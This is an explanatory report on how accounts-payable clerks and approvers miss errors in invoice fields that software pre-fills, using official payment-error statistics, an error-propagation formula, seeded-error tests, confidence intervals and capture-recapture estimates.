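The case shows that a second person can miss even an enormous error in a pre-filled field, although it involved no invoice extraction. The zeros came from a quirk of the screen, not from software reading a document, and nothing in the reports suggests that either employee trusted the computer's judgement. The employee who caught the error was looking at different evidence, the account balances.

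One incident cannot show how often second checks fail. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, but the reports don't include the number of such errors its checkers caught before processing.

The manager who approves Calder's invoice has a similar problem to Citigroup's second official. The approval screen shows the values the clerk accepted, and the manager may assume the clerk has checked them. The clerk may also be less careful because a manager will look at the invoice later. In simulator research by Skitka and her colleagues, two people working together were no better than one at avoiding automation bias.

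A clerk and a manager may miss the same errors even if both are careful. Suppose each catches 77 of 100 errors. If their misses were independent, only about five errors would get past both (0.23 × 0.23 × 100). Now suppose neither can spot 15 of the errors from the screen, for example because a highlight points to the wrong date, and each catches about 91% of the other 85. Each still catches about 77, but the second check reduces the number of missed errors from 23 to about 16 instead of five.

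A company can make the second check more independent by giving the approver different evidence, such as the supplier's agreed terms or its last few invoices.

### What payment audits count

Every two years, Scottish public bodies submit their supplier payments to a data-matching exercise that looks for duplicates. According to Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026), the 2024/25 exercise identified 260 duplicate payments worth £1.1 million. Each of the three previous exercises identified 144 to 147, worth £0.6 million to £0.8 million.

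Of the 260 payments, 37 came from late reviews of the previous exercise's matches, and many public bodies had improved their follow-up, so the increase doesn't show that clerks were making more mistakes. Audit Scotland warns that setting up the same supplier twice in the records makes duplicate payments more likely. It does not divide the 260 payments by cause, so a duplicate caused by software misreading an invoice number would look the same as one caused by the supplier sending two bills.

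One US Department of Defense system pays contractors more than $220 billion a year. *Commercial Pay*, a page on the US government's payment-accuracy website, estimates that in fiscal 2024 the system overpaid contractors by $73.28 million and underpaid them by $23.01 million. Together these errors came to 0.04% of the money paid. The estimate comes from a sample, and its margin of error was also 0.04 percentage points.

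The department attributed the overpayments mainly to staff entering payment terms incorrectly when contracts changed. This is the closest official example to Calder's due date, although the mistakes were in entering data, not in reviewing extracted values. The department requires a three-way match, a technician's review of the contract before payment, and a second review of any payment above $1 million. The errors still got through, though the page does not show how many of the payments were large enough for the second review.

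The page's text gives incorrectly entered payment terms as a cause, but an analyst who used only the standard categories would miss this. The categories place the whole $73.28 million under a failure to access the necessary information and under "Contractor or Provider Status".

The overall error rate can also move in the opposite direction to overpayments, as it did the next year.

| Estimated amount, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
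|---|---|---|
| Overpayments | 73.28 | 3.52 |
| Underpayments | 23.01 | 462.19 |
| Right amount and recipient, but the payment broke a rule | 0 | 751.84 |
| Too little documentation to tell | 0 | 169.62 |
| Total | 96.29 | 1,387.17 |
| Share of money paid | 0.04% | 0.62% |

Overpayments fell by 95% while the overall rate rose about fourteenfold. The department attributes much of the 2025 total to how it handled credits on invoices and to deliberately paying part of an invoice when it could not pay every line, neither of which has much to do with a clerk missing a wrong value.

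Other official sources add little about the causes. *Improper Payments*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, lists the same increase with the note "No reason provided", because the department's financial report did not explain it. GAO's total of $186 billion in improper federal payments for 2025 is even less useful for AP, since most of it comes from programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid.

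The department's inspector general also concluded that its estimates were not reliable, partly because the department had not established that the payment records behind them were complete (DoW OIG, *Audit of the Department of War's FY 2025 Compliance*, 2026). In fiscal 2019, the department used a sample to estimate that the contract-payment system had made no improper payments among $181 billion in payments (DoD IG, 2020).

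Companies that sell payment controls report much higher error rates. Bacudo reports in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (2026) that Trustmi prevented errors in $1 of every $48 of its customers' payments, or about 2%. Duplicates made up about half of the affected value and data-entry mistakes 20%. In a study by apexanalytix, duplicates made up only 18% of losses (Bacudo, *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP*, 2026). The two shares for duplicates are not directly comparable, because Trustmi counted payments it had stopped and apexanalytix counted lost profit.

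Both companies benefit from making payment errors look common. Their categories also leave the clerk's part unclear, since a "data-entry mistake" could mean that someone typed a wrong value or accepted one from software. The apexanalytix study traces many errors to other departments, as when a company cancels a service but nobody updates the payment system.

### Estimating the errors that reach payment

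Since audits rarely identify the cause, a company has to work forward from the extraction errors:

Errors paid = *N* × *e* × [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)] × (1 − *c*)

- *N* is the number of extracted fields.
- *e* is the share that the software gets wrong.
- *a* is the share of wrong fields that no clerk sees, because the invoice skips review.
- *d* is the detection rate for the wrong fields that clerks do see.
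- *c* is the share of the remaining errors that later controls catch before payment.

Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices with eight fields each. The inputs below are illustrative. The 77% detection rate is the share of wrong-cell values that people caught in the emissions-table experiment, and the rest are assumptions.

| Stage | Calculation | Wrong fields |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 80,000 × 2% | 1,600 |
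| Never shown to a clerk | 1,600 × 25% | 400 |
| Shown to a clerk but missed | 1,200 × 23% | 276 |
| Reaching later controls | 400 + 276 | 676 |
| Reaching payment | 676 × 50% | 338 |

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Errors paid |
|---|---|
| None | 338 |
| Detection rate rises from 77% to 90% | 260 |
| Share never shown falls from 25% to 12.5% | 261 |
| Clerks catch every error they see | 200 |
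| Extraction error rate falls from 2% to 1% | 169 |
| Later controls catch 75% instead of 50% | 169 |

Raising the detection rate to 90% has almost the same effect as halving the share of errors that nobody sees. Which is cheaper depends on the company, because showing clerks more of the errors usually requires a stricter confidence threshold, which gives them more invoices to review. Even perfect reviewers would miss the 200 errors that they never see.

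The share of wrong fields that skip review can be very different from the share of invoices that do. Suppose 75% of the invoices in the example skip review. If confidence scores were no better than chance at identifying errors, about 75% of the wrong fields would skip review too, and 646 errors would reach payment. The assumption that only 25% of wrong fields skip review therefore depends on fairly good scores.

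The formula can also underestimate the errors that reach payment if clerks and later controls are good at catching the same errors. Suppose half of the 1,600 wrong fields are prices and half are due dates or account codes. Clerks catch 94% of the wrong prices they see and 60% of the other errors they see. Later controls catch 90% of the remaining price errors and 10% of the others. The average catch rates are still 77% for clerks and 50% for later controls, but about 420 errors reach payment, nearly all of them in due dates and account codes. A company should therefore calculate the errors for each type of field separately and add the results.

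Clerks can also introduce errors. If they review 20,000 of the fields, including the 1,200 wrong ones, and change 0.5% of the right values to wrong ones, they add 94 errors that the formula does not count. The formula also leaves out errors that the supplier made and the software copied correctly, such as an overcharge. It gives every error the same weight, although one payment to a criminal's bank account could cost more than all the other errors combined.

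### Testing clerks with planted errors

Normal records aren't enough to calculate the detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the clerks missed. A seeded-error test solves this by planting a known number of errors. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of prohibited items to X-rays of real bags.

The company should plant several errors of each type its software actually makes, such as misread digits, dates from footers, invented invoice numbers and wrong account codes. Each planted error should look like a real one of its kind. If the software usually gives a footer date a high confidence score, the planted one should also have a high score, no warning, and a highlight on the footer. To test whether clerks catch a changed bank account, the company also has to alter the invoice image, because otherwise the clerk could find the error by comparing the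 value with the page.

Errors also need to stay about as rare as usual during the test, since clerks may become more careful if they suddenly find many. In the example, 1,200 of the 20,000 fields that clerks review are wrong, or 6%. Planting 100 more would raise this to 6.5%, which few clerks would notice. At eight fields per invoice and 45 seconds per review, the test would cover 2,500 invoices and take about 31 hours of work, so the company could spread it over several weeks.

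The system must keep a list of the planted errors and correct them before any payment is made. If it waits until just before payment to correct them, the company can also see which errors the three-way match and the second approver catch, and so estimate *c*. The software must not learn from the planted errors, or it could start making the same mistakes.

Lonkar recommends recording the unclear cases that reviewers escalate, as well as caught errors, missed errors and false alarms. This matters for bank accounts because a clerk who asks a supervisor about Calder's new account has neither corrected it nor missed the problem.

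To separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes, the company can leave the normally pre-filled fields blank in some reviews and ask the clerk to fill them in from the invoice. The system should randomly assign each invoice to a blank or pre-filled review, so that every clerk does both kinds and differences in how careful clerks are don't distort the comparison.

Suppose clerks accept 23 of 100 planted values, and get 8 of 100 wrong when the same fields are blank. The 8% shows how difficult the fields are without a proposed value, and the extra 15 percentage points are the effect of showing one. With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly be from 5 to 25 points. The company should also record what clerks type in the blank fields. If many enter 20 April for Calder's due date, the invoice itself is confusing. If they enter other wrong dates, they are probably making typing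 errors.

Clerks should know that the company tests them with planted errors, even if they don't know which invoices contain them. The results are also fairer than ordinary error counts, which include only the errors that someone finds. In the US contract-payment system, for example, technicians' appraisal standards use such a count and allow no more than five errors a quarter.

### How much a test can show

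If clerks catch 77 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 68% to 84%. With the other inputs unchanged, the number of errors paid in the example could range from 296 to 392. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many planted errors. If clerks caught 308 of 400, the interval would run from about 73% to 81%.

Results for each type of error are much less certain. If the 100 planted errors include 20 wrong due dates and clerks catch 15, their true detection rate for that type could be from about 53% to 89%. The company would need to run the test longer or concentrate on the few types that matter most.

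Even if clerks catch all 100 errors, their true miss rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, at 95% confidence. The US department's estimate of zero improper payments was weak for the same reason. If a random sample of 1,000 payments contained no errors, the same calculation shows that the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. On $181 billion, that would be about $540 million if the errors were spread evenly by value.

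A company that tests several types of error is more likely to be misled about at least one of them. Lonkar points out that separate 95% limits do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. A simple correction for five types is to use a 99% limit for each. If clerks caught all 20 errors of one type, the highest plausible miss rate would then be about 21%, instead of 14% with a 95% limit.

These calculations assume that the results are independent, but results from the same clerk are usually correlated. Suppose five clerks review 20 planted errors each, and the correlation within each clerk's results is 0.1. The 100 results then provide about as much information as 34 independent ones (100 ÷ [1 + 19 × 0.1]), and the interval around 77% would widen to about 61% to 88%. Planting errors across more clerks and suppliers would narrow the interval more than giving the same few clerks more errors.

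To estimate how many real errors skip review, the company has to take a random sample of the fields that no clerk saw and check them carefully against the invoices, preferably by retyping them without seeing the extracted values. Planted errors don't measure this. In the example, 400 of the 60,000 fields that skip review are wrong, or one in 150. A sample of 300 would contain only about two errors, so the company would probably need to sample several thousand fields.

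### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

A company could avoid planting errors by having two people review the same invoices separately and comparing what they find. Suppose each finds 77 errors, including 59 that both find. The first reviewer has then found 59 of the 77 errors the second found, or about 77%. If the first reviewer finds the same share of all errors, there are about 100 in total (77 ÷ 0.77). Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

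The method fails when both reviewers miss the same errors. In the earlier example, the clerk and the manager each caught 77 of 100 errors, but 15 of the 100 were errors that neither could spot. Both would catch about 70 of the same errors. The company would calculate a detection rate of 91% for each person and a total of about 85 errors. Since the two had found 84 between them, it would conclude that only one was left, when there were 16.

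Both reviewers are more likely to accept the same error when the software shows them the same misleading highlight, as with Calder's due date. The more often this happens, the more reliable their work appears, because the errors they do find overlap closely.

A seeded test avoids this problem because the company knows how many errors it planted. But it measures only the types of error that someone thought to include. To find other types, the company can compare a sample of paid invoices with evidence the reviewers did not use, such as purchase contracts and the suppliers' account statements.
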